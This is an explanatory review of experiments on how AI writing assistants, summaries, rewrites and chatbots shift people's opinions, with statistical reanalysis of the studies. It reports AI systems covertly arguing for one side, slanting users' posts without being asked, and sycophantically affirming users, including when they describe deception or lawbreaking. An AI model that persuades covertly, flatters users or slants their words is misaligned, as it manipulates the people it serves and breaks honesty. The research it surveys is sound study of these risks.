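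In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both comparisons come from logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than percentages. Doubling the odds would raise a share of 28% to about 44%, not 56%. Each assistant moved the average post by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

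Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, produced about 25% jointly with the model and accepted 11.5% whole, so most were not blindly accepting suggestions to finish the paid task sooner. About one in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. Haste seems to have played a part, since the shift on the scale from −1 to 1 was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants chose how long to spend, so the slower writers may also have had more to say and held firmer views.

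A post that contains the model's words will lean towards the model's side, so the survey after the writing task is better evidence of a change in opinion. It asked whether, overall, social media is good for society. The researchers separated this question from the task to make its purpose less obvious. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% in the group with the favourable assistant, a difference of d = 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by d = 0.19. People with opposite assistants ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and using a tool can't by itself explain this gap, because both groups used one.

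Survey answers shifted less than half as much as the writing did, as one would expect if people accepted some sentences they did not fully believe. Readers of the posts would not know this. Jakesch and colleagues include these readers in their account of latent persuasion, because slanted suggestions change what writers publish, and the published text may then influence its readers. The experiment did not test whether the posts influenced readers.

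Some suggestions may have persuaded participants by ordinary argument, giving them reasons they had not thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the assistant influenced participants' writing from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weak evidence, because the judges rated the suggested text that participants accepted along with what they wrote themselves. If participants accepted suggestions at a steady rate, their posts would lean towards the model's side equally throughout, whatever they came to believe.

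### Autocomplete compared with a list

A better test is to give people the same arguments without the autocomplete. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, one of which included this test.

| | 2023 experiment | 2026, experiment 1 | 2026, experiment 2 |
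|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | social media | standardised testing | death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Slant | for or against | for | liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Main comparison | no assistant | no assistant; list of arguments | no assistant |
| Opinion before writing | recalled afterwards | not measured | measured weeks earlier |

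*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words, all in favour of testing. Another group read a fixed list of the AI system's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. A control group wrote without help. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

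Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. Dolan gives this figure for the first experiment, while Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives it for the whole study.

The average would shift by half a point if every second person moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to a mild yes. The scale spans four points from the lowest answer to the highest, so the shift would be about 11 or 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible for a five-point question, d would be about 0.4, roughly twice the survey effect of 2023. The shift also looks slightly larger than the average of 9.4 points for persuasive chatbots in the study of UK adults, but the topics, participants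 and answer scales were all different, so it would be a mistake to rank the two methods on these numbers.

The autocomplete also moved opinions more than the list did. The researchers conclude that the assistant changes opinions partly by leading people to include slanted views in their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes more cautiously that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. Either way, the information may still account for part of the effect.

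The explanation for the difference between the group given a list of arguments and the group given the assistant depends on whether both took in the same information. A participant can skim a list and forget most of it before she starts to write. An autocomplete suggestion appears at the cursor when she has stopped to think, and it usually continues the point she was making. People with the assistant may therefore have read the arguments more carefully, more often, and when they were relevant. In that case the assistant would have delivered the arguments more effectively, which is a different explanation from the one the researchers favour. One way to separate the two explanations would be to show suggestions at the same moments but remove the option to accept them.

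As in 2023, some of the suggestions included reasons. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of suggesting arguments to writers than about the effect of word choice alone.

### Opinions measured weeks earlier

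The first 2026 experiment, like the 2023 one, did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task. In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers asked weeks beforehand, so participants had time to forget their answers. Each participant then wrote about one of the four topics with suggestions from GPT-4.

Participants' opinions moved from their starting point towards the assistant's side, while the control group showed no such shift, so news events and drift towards the middle are unlikely explanations. The suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others, so the result doesn't depend on one political direction. Participants still moved when the researchers had warned them about the slant, so the effect did not seem to depend on being unaware of it.

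Participants in the study wrote essays with the assistant and rated their own opinions afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the study as if the assistant had completed their survey answers. That would make the finding trivial, because a slanted tool would have filled in slanted answers.

### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants in the first experiment of 2026 accepted none of the suggested words, but Dolan reports that their opinions also shifted. Williams-Ceci concluded that seeing the suggestions may be enough to influence people.

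This result doesn't come from a randomised comparison, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who refused every suggestion may already have differed from the control group, but the most likely difference would have made any effect look smaller. In the 2023 study, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the 2026 study, those who refused everything were on average more sceptical of testing beforehand than the control group, yet they ended up closer to the assistant's side.

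*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rejected suggestion can still affect a text. The researchers reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from 2023 and used language models to sort suggestions and sentences into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family. Participants who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text, and participants had typed about half of that text themselves.

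Part of this association could come from writers influencing the suggestions. The model continues whatever a person has typed, so someone who starts to write about addiction will receive suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. But that influence doesn't explain the differences between the randomly assigned groups. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

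The time participants spent on their posts also suggests that they read the model's proposed text whether or not they used it. The model supplied 31% of the text on average, but participants with an assistant finished only about 20 seconds sooner than the control group, which averaged 269 seconds. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. To estimate how much of that was ordinary pausing, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the control group and got 72 seconds. They attribute the remaining 37 to 42 seconds to reading and judging the suggestions.

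### Did people notice?

After the 2023 experiment, participants rated whether the assistant's suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those whose opinion matched the assistant's said they were not. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% said they were not, and more than half still called them balanced. In the 2026 study, roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions balanced, according to Science News.

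However, the question combines whether the suggestions were reasonable with whether they were balanced. A suggestion that social media helps people stay in touch with distant relatives is reasonable, even if the next four suggestions also favour social media. A participant who noticed the slant but thought each sentence sensible might have agreed with the statement.

Participants also reported whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. In the 2023 study, about 34% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said it had, compared with about 20% of those who did not. In the 2026 study, most participants said it had not influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues take such answers as a sign that people were often unaware of the influence.

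But many of the people who denied any influence may have been right. In 2023, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who said that social media is good by 10 percentage points. A change in one answer out of ten would be enough to produce this, and the other nine people could truthfully say that the assistant had not changed their minds. To show that influence goes unnoticed, researchers would need to check how many of the people whose opinions changed were aware of it. This is possible in principle with the second experiment of 2026, which recorded opinions weeks earlier, although individual answers also vary for other reasons.

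A less prominent result from 2023 is stronger evidence. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media beforehand. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions nearly the same, yet the assistants shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation, about two thirds of the shift in current opinions. People who had noticed their views change should have reported a different earlier opinion. Many seem instead to have assumed they had always held something like the new one, though some may only have wanted to look consistent.

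Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write with a slanted assistant and then explain, during a replay of their session, what they had been thinking. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. A third saw in the replay that the text had moved away from their original neutral stance, but was content with that because they could have changed it at any time.

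These writers noticed the suggestions and judged each one before using it, but they could not judge the selection because they never saw the points the assistant left out. Feeling in control of every sentence may even have made it harder to see that the assistant had chosen the subjects. One participant, however, remarked on how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another wrote a counterargument on the same topic. The assistant still influenced what the second participant wrote about, but probably not which side that person took.

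### Weaker suggestions and firmer views

The studies that measured attitudes come from a closely connected group. Four of the six researchers on the 2026 paper also worked on the 2023 experiment, and Bhat and colleagues reused that experiment's data. The second 2026 experiment repeated the main result with new participants, new topics and a different model, but a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

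Other researchers' work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of suggestion. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some of them with a tool that offered up to three possible next words, as a phone keyboard does. The suggested words followed gender stereotypes in some stories, for example "he" for a doctor, and went against them in others.

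Suggestions that went against stereotypes sometimes led participants to write more stories that did so too, but participants overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. Even when every suggestion contradicted the stereotype, participants never wrote more stories against it than in line with it. For example, most stories about a president were still about a man. Baumler and Daumé regard this as an upper limit on what such suggestions can do, because a real product would not push so consistently in one direction.

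The experiment measured what people wrote, not their attitudes, so it doesn't contradict the survey results. It does show that writers can resist suggestions, and these writers may have done so for at least two reasons. First, a single word contains no argument and is easy to replace. Dhillon and colleagues found in earlier work, which Baumler and Daumé discuss, that AI suggestions influenced people's opinions especially when the suggestions were as long as a paragraph. Second, assumptions about gender may be harder to shift than opinions about social media. The stories differed from the essays in both respects, so these studies can't show which reason matters more.

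### From a slanted assistant to ordinary writing

The researchers deliberately made their assistants strongly one-sided to find out what such tools could do. A commercial assistant will usually have weaker and less consistent preferences. Bhat and colleagues warn that frequent, opinionated suggestions may have exaggerated the effects, and they limit their strongest conclusions to assistants that make such suggestions. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones write more convincingly, which could increase their influence, but their developers may have trained them to avoid taking sides.

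The tasks were short and the stakes were low. In 2023, participants spent an average of 5.9 minutes on the study and earned $1.50. Baumler and Daumé note that paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to check that the text expresses what they mean, so researchers may overestimate the influence of longer suggestions. Someone writing to an employer or posting under their own name would probably check more carefully.

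No experiment in this line of work has followed participants for weeks or months after they used an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues expected the change in their participants to be temporary, but they also argue that a single-session experiment could underestimate the influence of a tool that people use every day, particularly if millions of people use the same model and its phrases end up in the training data of later models. The effects of repeated exposure might add up, or they might shrink each time as people learn to ignore the suggestions or run into the same few arguments again.

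Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the outcome of an election. With millions of users, suggestions could change that many people's opinions even if their effect were very small. But the calculation assumes that the suggestions favour the same candidate for most users, that people who change an answer about fracking would also change their vote, and that the change lasts until election day. The experiments did not test any of these assumptions, because they measured opinions on issues shortly after a single writing task.

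## Slanted summaries, rewrites and agreement without an aim to persuade

The assistants in the autocomplete experiments favoured one side because researchers had instructed them to. Most people use language models without such instructions, to summarise an event, tidy up a post or get advice. A model may still slant the result, because training can give it leanings that nobody chose. Researchers then have to find the slant in the text before they can test whether it changes anyone's opinion.

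### Summaries of two historical events

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI summaries of history affect readers' political views. Its 1,912 US participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

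Each participant read one of four versions, assigned at random. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions to adopt, based on survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so any slant had to come from wording, emphasis or selection.

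After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate or whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. They did not ask for opinions before participants read the summaries.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
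|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summary's effect would be 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, about half the effect of the deliberately liberal version and roughly equal to that of the conservative one.

The result for the default version is uncertain, however. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect on any group. This could be because smaller groups give less precise estimates. But a further analysis, which compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect, gave moderate support for no effect in each group. That is hard to reconcile with the overall effect, which has to come from some of these readers. The result for the liberal version is better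 supported, because that version moved all three groups by about 0.2. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

The comparison also doesn't show which text was slanted, because Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. The difference of 0.10 means only that the two sources left readers with different opinions. Better evidence of a leaning in GPT-4o is that it tended to frame many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

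### Improving a post without changing its meaning

A model can also introduce slant when people ask it to edit their own words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute asked nine language models to improve people's Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also had the models draft posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and the death penalty. In both tasks, they told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original.

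In one example of this worry, a user writes that AI might be a useful tool for personalising education, and the model rewrites the post as a call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The new version takes the same side as the original but is much more enthusiastic, and the user may publish it simply because it reads better.

To score such changes, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each topic they calculated the average numbers for human texts in favour and for human texts against. A post's score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it resembles more. They repeated this with five embedding models and gave the more accurate ones more weight. The bias of an edit is then

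*bias = score of the edited post − score of the original post*

A post that goes from 0.70 to 0.80 has a bias of +0.10. The main analysis left out edits that switched a post to the opposite side, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Including them gave similar results.

The researchers averaged this bias over posts from both sides, so it measures the net shift toward one side. If posts on both sides became equally more extreme, the changes would cancel out.

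Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly moved posts in the same direction, although a few showed no significant bias on some topics. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*, the models moved posts towards positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against positions including atheism and the death penalty.

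Asking models for their opinions would not have revealed all of this bias, because their stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the bias in their edits. For example, they expressed favourable opinions of atheism but still made posts about it less favourable.

The scoring method measures resemblance to other people's texts, so style could affect the scores. If supporters of feminism in the data wrote more formally than its opponents, polishing any post would make it look more feminist. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues instructed the models to adopt various ideological viewpoints. The scores moved in the expected directions, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but style may still affect them. The researchers suggest involving human participants to reduce the influence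 of scoring errors.

### One instruction behind Grok's explanations

A platform can also add slant through the instructions it gives a model. On X, users can click "Explain this post" to get background information from Grok, the platform's own model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from instructions X has published and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as in favour, neutral or against.

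For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an interval from 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions contain four guidelines for a good explanation, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The third is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic about one's views). Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant. The posts were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between pro-life and pro-choice posts can't explain the change.

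Grok's slant was the opposite of Gemma's, which had made posts more favourable to abortion. Even when many models share a leaning, users of a particular product may therefore see a different one. The audit was small, though, and covered only one topic, with posts from 2016.

### From edited posts to a simulated network

Both analyses measured text, and nobody's opinion changed in either of them. The claim that such slant can shift collective opinion comes from a mathematical model of a social network. In this model, people repeatedly update their opinions by combining their original view with what others seem to think:

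*new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that others appear to hold*

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. An AI system that edits posts changes the opinions their writers appear to hold. People who read the edited posts move slightly towards the system's leaning. Their next posts reflect this shift, and the system edits those too.

In the simplest case, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift is

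*long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))*

The one-off bias is the average change that editing makes to people's original opinions, and m is the share of the difference between two posts that survives editing. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so a one-off bias of 3 points would grow into a long-run shift of 5.7 points.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated AI edits with Gemma's measured biases on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users relied on AI for their posts, the average opinion about abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest figure across the settings they tried.

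The simulation placed simulated people on a real network. It assumes that these users accept every edit and that everyone's opinions move towards the views in the posts they read. If readers ignore small changes in tone, the network has no effect to amplify, so it matters whether edited text persuades people more than the original.

### Whether AI-assisted paragraphs persuade readers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real readers. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs explaining their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI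 version to their own in 63% of cases.

About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. The researchers call such differences in perception "distortions". Because readers judged how extreme a writer seemed, this method can detect when AI strengthens views on both sides. Those changes would cancel out in the average bias of the Twitter edits.

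For the persuasion experiment, the researchers recruited 7,996 new readers. Each read five paragraphs on different subjects and rated their agreement with a political proposal before and after each one. One paragraph was a control about something unrelated, such as coral reefs. The other four came from 400 pairs, each consisting of a person's own paragraph and the AI-assisted version. The researchers used the 200 pairs with the least distortion and the 200 with the most.

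Overall, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than human paragraphs did. The AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, but not significantly different where it had changed them little.

So AI had a larger advantage where distortion was greater. But the measure of distortion averages absolute differences over 20 scales, including clarity, relevance and various emotions. A paragraph that states the same opinion but explains it better can score high on this measure, so the result doesn't show that a more extreme stance persuades readers.

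The researchers also sorted existing pairs by the amount of distortion rather than assigning it at random, and in the main study AI had changed impressions most where a person's own writing was weakest. Suppose every AI-assisted paragraph moves readers by 5 points, while a strong writer's own paragraph moves them by 5 and a weak writer's by 2. AI then has an advantage of 0 points over the strong writer and 3 over the weak one, although its text is equally persuasive in both cases. Röttger and colleagues attribute their result specifically to distortion, but it could also mean that AI helps weak writers most.

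These paragraphs state a position and give reasons for it, so they count as explicit argument. The influence is unintended only in that nobody asked the models to make the case more persuasive than the writer had. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can persuade without being told to, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone.

Instructions to preserve the writer's view seem to offer little protection. In another study, Röttger and colleagues told the models not to make opinions seem more extreme. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It worked better to have reward models, which the *Science* study had used to pick persuasive replies, pick the draft closest to the writer's stance. This cut the increase to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version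 fell from 59% to 49%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear than ordinary AI drafts did, and writers had liked seeming confident and clear.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The 49% is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60.

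A sycophantic chatbot sides with each user, so it encourages supporters of rent control to support it and opponents to oppose it. A study that measures average movement towards one position could therefore miss the chatbot's influence completely, as in this invented example with four people.

| Person | Support before (0–100) | Support after | Certainty before (0–100) | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
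| Ann | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Carla | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Dev | 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

Average support stays at 50, so the estimated effect on support is zero. Researchers can see more if they also calculate how far each answer lies from the midpoint:

*extremity = | rating − 50 |*

Average extremity rises from 20 to 25. The gap between the two opponents and the two supporters, a measure of polarisation, grows from 40 to 50 points. Ann and Dev do not change their ratings, and only their answers about certainty show that the conversation affected them. Being more certain may make them harder to persuade later.

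Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured the extremity and certainty of people's attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots increased both, while conversations with chatbots that challenged the user reduced both. The effect came from the one-sided selection of facts, not from validation of the user's views, which made the conversations more enjoyable. Selecting facts in this way resembles emphasis framing, except that the user's opinion determines which facts the chatbot emphasises.

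Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues reacted similarly, often describing chatbots that only echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking users whether a chatbot is biased is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy.

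### Agreement from an ordinary chatbot

Experiments with deliberately sycophantic chatbots don't settle what ordinary chatbots do. In their review, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. They also note that Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with AI that avoided agreeing, so those experiments can't show how either differs from using no AI.

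Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI in their own experiment. About 1,500 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

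To measure slant, the researchers listed 201 considerations for or against the possible choices and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in the conversations. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Users might have steered the conversation that way, so the researchers also examined the chatbot's first replies to standard opening messages. In those replies, the chatbot was still 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models they tested.

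They defined polarisation as the gap in average choices between people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other, as in the example of Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it less, which shows that agreement influences people, but even this version left choices no further apart than they were without AI.

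Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. If six of ten considerations support a user's leaning, four still oppose it, and those four may be the ones he hadn't thought of. This explanation fits unfamiliar decisions better than political disputes, where people have often already heard the other side's arguments. Few of the 30 decisions involved public policy, so the findings may not apply to views on abortion or immigration.

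Participants also became more confident in their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on questions of preference. Choices converged while confidence rose, so researchers can't use one measure as a substitute for the other. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, so some of the added confidence there was probably justified. Researchers can't check this for questions of preference, because there is no accuracy to measure.

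People can also become more confident without getting better answers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 participants to discover a hidden rule and compared an unmodified chatbot with feedback designed to confirm or contradict their guesses. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could measure confidence and success separately. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of what one already believes.

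## The view that experiments overstate influence in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers had participants use an AI system and chose the subject. Outside a study, people make these choices themselves, and many may never discuss tax policy with a chatbot. Kalla, Simon and others therefore think that experiments overstate how far AI systems change opinions in ordinary use. They accept that a chatbot can persuade someone who is already talking to it about politics, but doubt that many people will have such conversations.

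The argument draws on a model by the political scientist John Zaller, in which people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) observes that most studies examine attitude change "under enforced exposure". If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 2% of the population has that conversation, average opinion moves by 0.2 points.

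Simon thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone. Payment may matter less once a conversation has begun. In the large study of UK adults, participants on average kept talking well after they could have left with full pay. The biggest difference between experiments and ordinary use is therefore probably how many conversations start, rather than how long they last.

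### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In November 2026, Kalla reported a field experiment in which people used a chatbot for two months, and measured the effect on their opinions. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

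Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on the two-option question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, and by 21 points on the two-option question.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His design supports this conclusion better than a survey experiment could, because its result depends on both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did.

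The abstract of Kalla's paper omits the confidence interval, the dropout rate, how often the policy came up, and how many users encountered even one covert argument, all of which would help to interpret the result.

For a rough estimate of the precision, suppose the three groups were equal in size, nobody dropped out, and answers before and after the eight weeks correlated at 0.8. The interval around 0.034 would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09. On these assumptions, Kalla could not rule out that the covert chatbot had no effect, but he could rule out an effect anywhere near 0.36. Dropouts would widen the interval and could also bias the result, for instance if people left because their chatbot kept contradicting them.

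### The effect of assignment and the effect of exposure

The missing count of exposed users matters most, because two very different situations could produce the same small average.

Suppose researchers give 1,000 people a chatbot that argues covertly against a sugar tax, and give another 1,000 an ordinary chatbot. Over eight weeks, 100 people in the first group mention the tax. The chatbot's argument lowers their support by 10 points, and the other 900 people don't change. Average support in the first group falls by

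*(100 × 10 + 900 × 0) / 1,000 = 1 point*

This is the effect of being assigned to the chatbot, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. The effect on the people who encountered the argument is 10 points. The first effect is useful for predicting what would happen if a company secretly changed its chatbot, and the second for judging whether covert arguments are persuasive.

Researchers can't find the second number by comparing those 100 people with the whole control group, because people who talk to a chatbot about taxes may differ from people who don't. They can divide instead:

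*effect per exposed person = effect of assignment / share of people exposed*

In the example, this is 1 / 0.10 = 10 points. The division is valid only if the chatbot does not affect people who never encounter its argument, which is plausible when it behaves normally on every other subject.

The same division gives a range of possible explanations for Kalla's result.

| Assumed share of users who met a covert argument | Implied effect on those users (standard deviations) |
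|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.136 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If the policy came up for only one user in ten, covert argument was about as persuasive as the open conversation, and the overall effect was small because people seldom raised the subject. The effect could then grow considerably if people discussed politics with chatbots more often, for example before an election. If every user encountered the argument, covert argument itself was weak, and more political conversation would probably increase the effect much less.

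Media researchers face the same difficulty. They often use a persuasion rate, which divides by exposure and also by the share of people who were not already on the persuader's side. If a chatbot raises support for a policy from 40% to 41%, and 10% of users meet its argument, the rate is

*(0.41 − 0.40) / 0.10 × 1 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17*

About one in six exposed people who could have changed sides did so. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, applies this method to donations, and its estimate depends strongly on exposure. The persuasion rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached its whole potential audience, but about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of that audience.

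Timing also makes the two results in Kalla's experiment hard to compare. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, whereas a covert argument may have come up in the second week, leaving six weeks for its effect to fade. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot initially raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. A decline of that size could explain part of the difference between covert and open persuasion, but hardly a tenfold difference by itself.

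### How often people ask about politics

Surveys give some idea of how many users might encounter a political argument. An October 2026 Pew Research Center poll found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for election information during that year's campaign, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American Study"). In February, 42% had said they used chatbots to look for information of any kind. So most people who use chatbots to find information seem not to have asked about the election.

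The newspaper also describes a trial by Yale researchers in which 36% of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week asked one to help them choose a candidate. Weekly users are not typical voters, and people who know they are in a study about chatbots and elections may ask more political questions than usual. But users who do ask give the chatbot a good opportunity to influence them. Once participants had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

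People can also come across AI-written political information without opening a chatbot. The audit on CITP Blog cites a finding that 65% of Americans see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Few of these summaries will concern politics, and they are much shorter than a conversation, but someone who searches for a candidate's name may read one without having chosen to consult an AI system.

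### What the field experiment did not test

Kalla's chatbot argued about one economic policy, but a company that wanted to change its users' political outlook could slant answers about taxes, immigration, energy and the candidates. If each of ten subjects came up for 10% of users, independently of the others, about 65% of users would see at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real share would be lower because someone who asks about taxes is also more likely to ask about immigration, but those users would see slanted answers repeatedly.

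The experiment also did not test suggested wording. A writing assistant can suggest phrases whenever people write about a political subject, even if they would never ask a chatbot for an opinion. However, the autocomplete experiments don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the essay topics. Someone who uses a writing assistant mainly for work emails may never see a suggestion about the death penalty.

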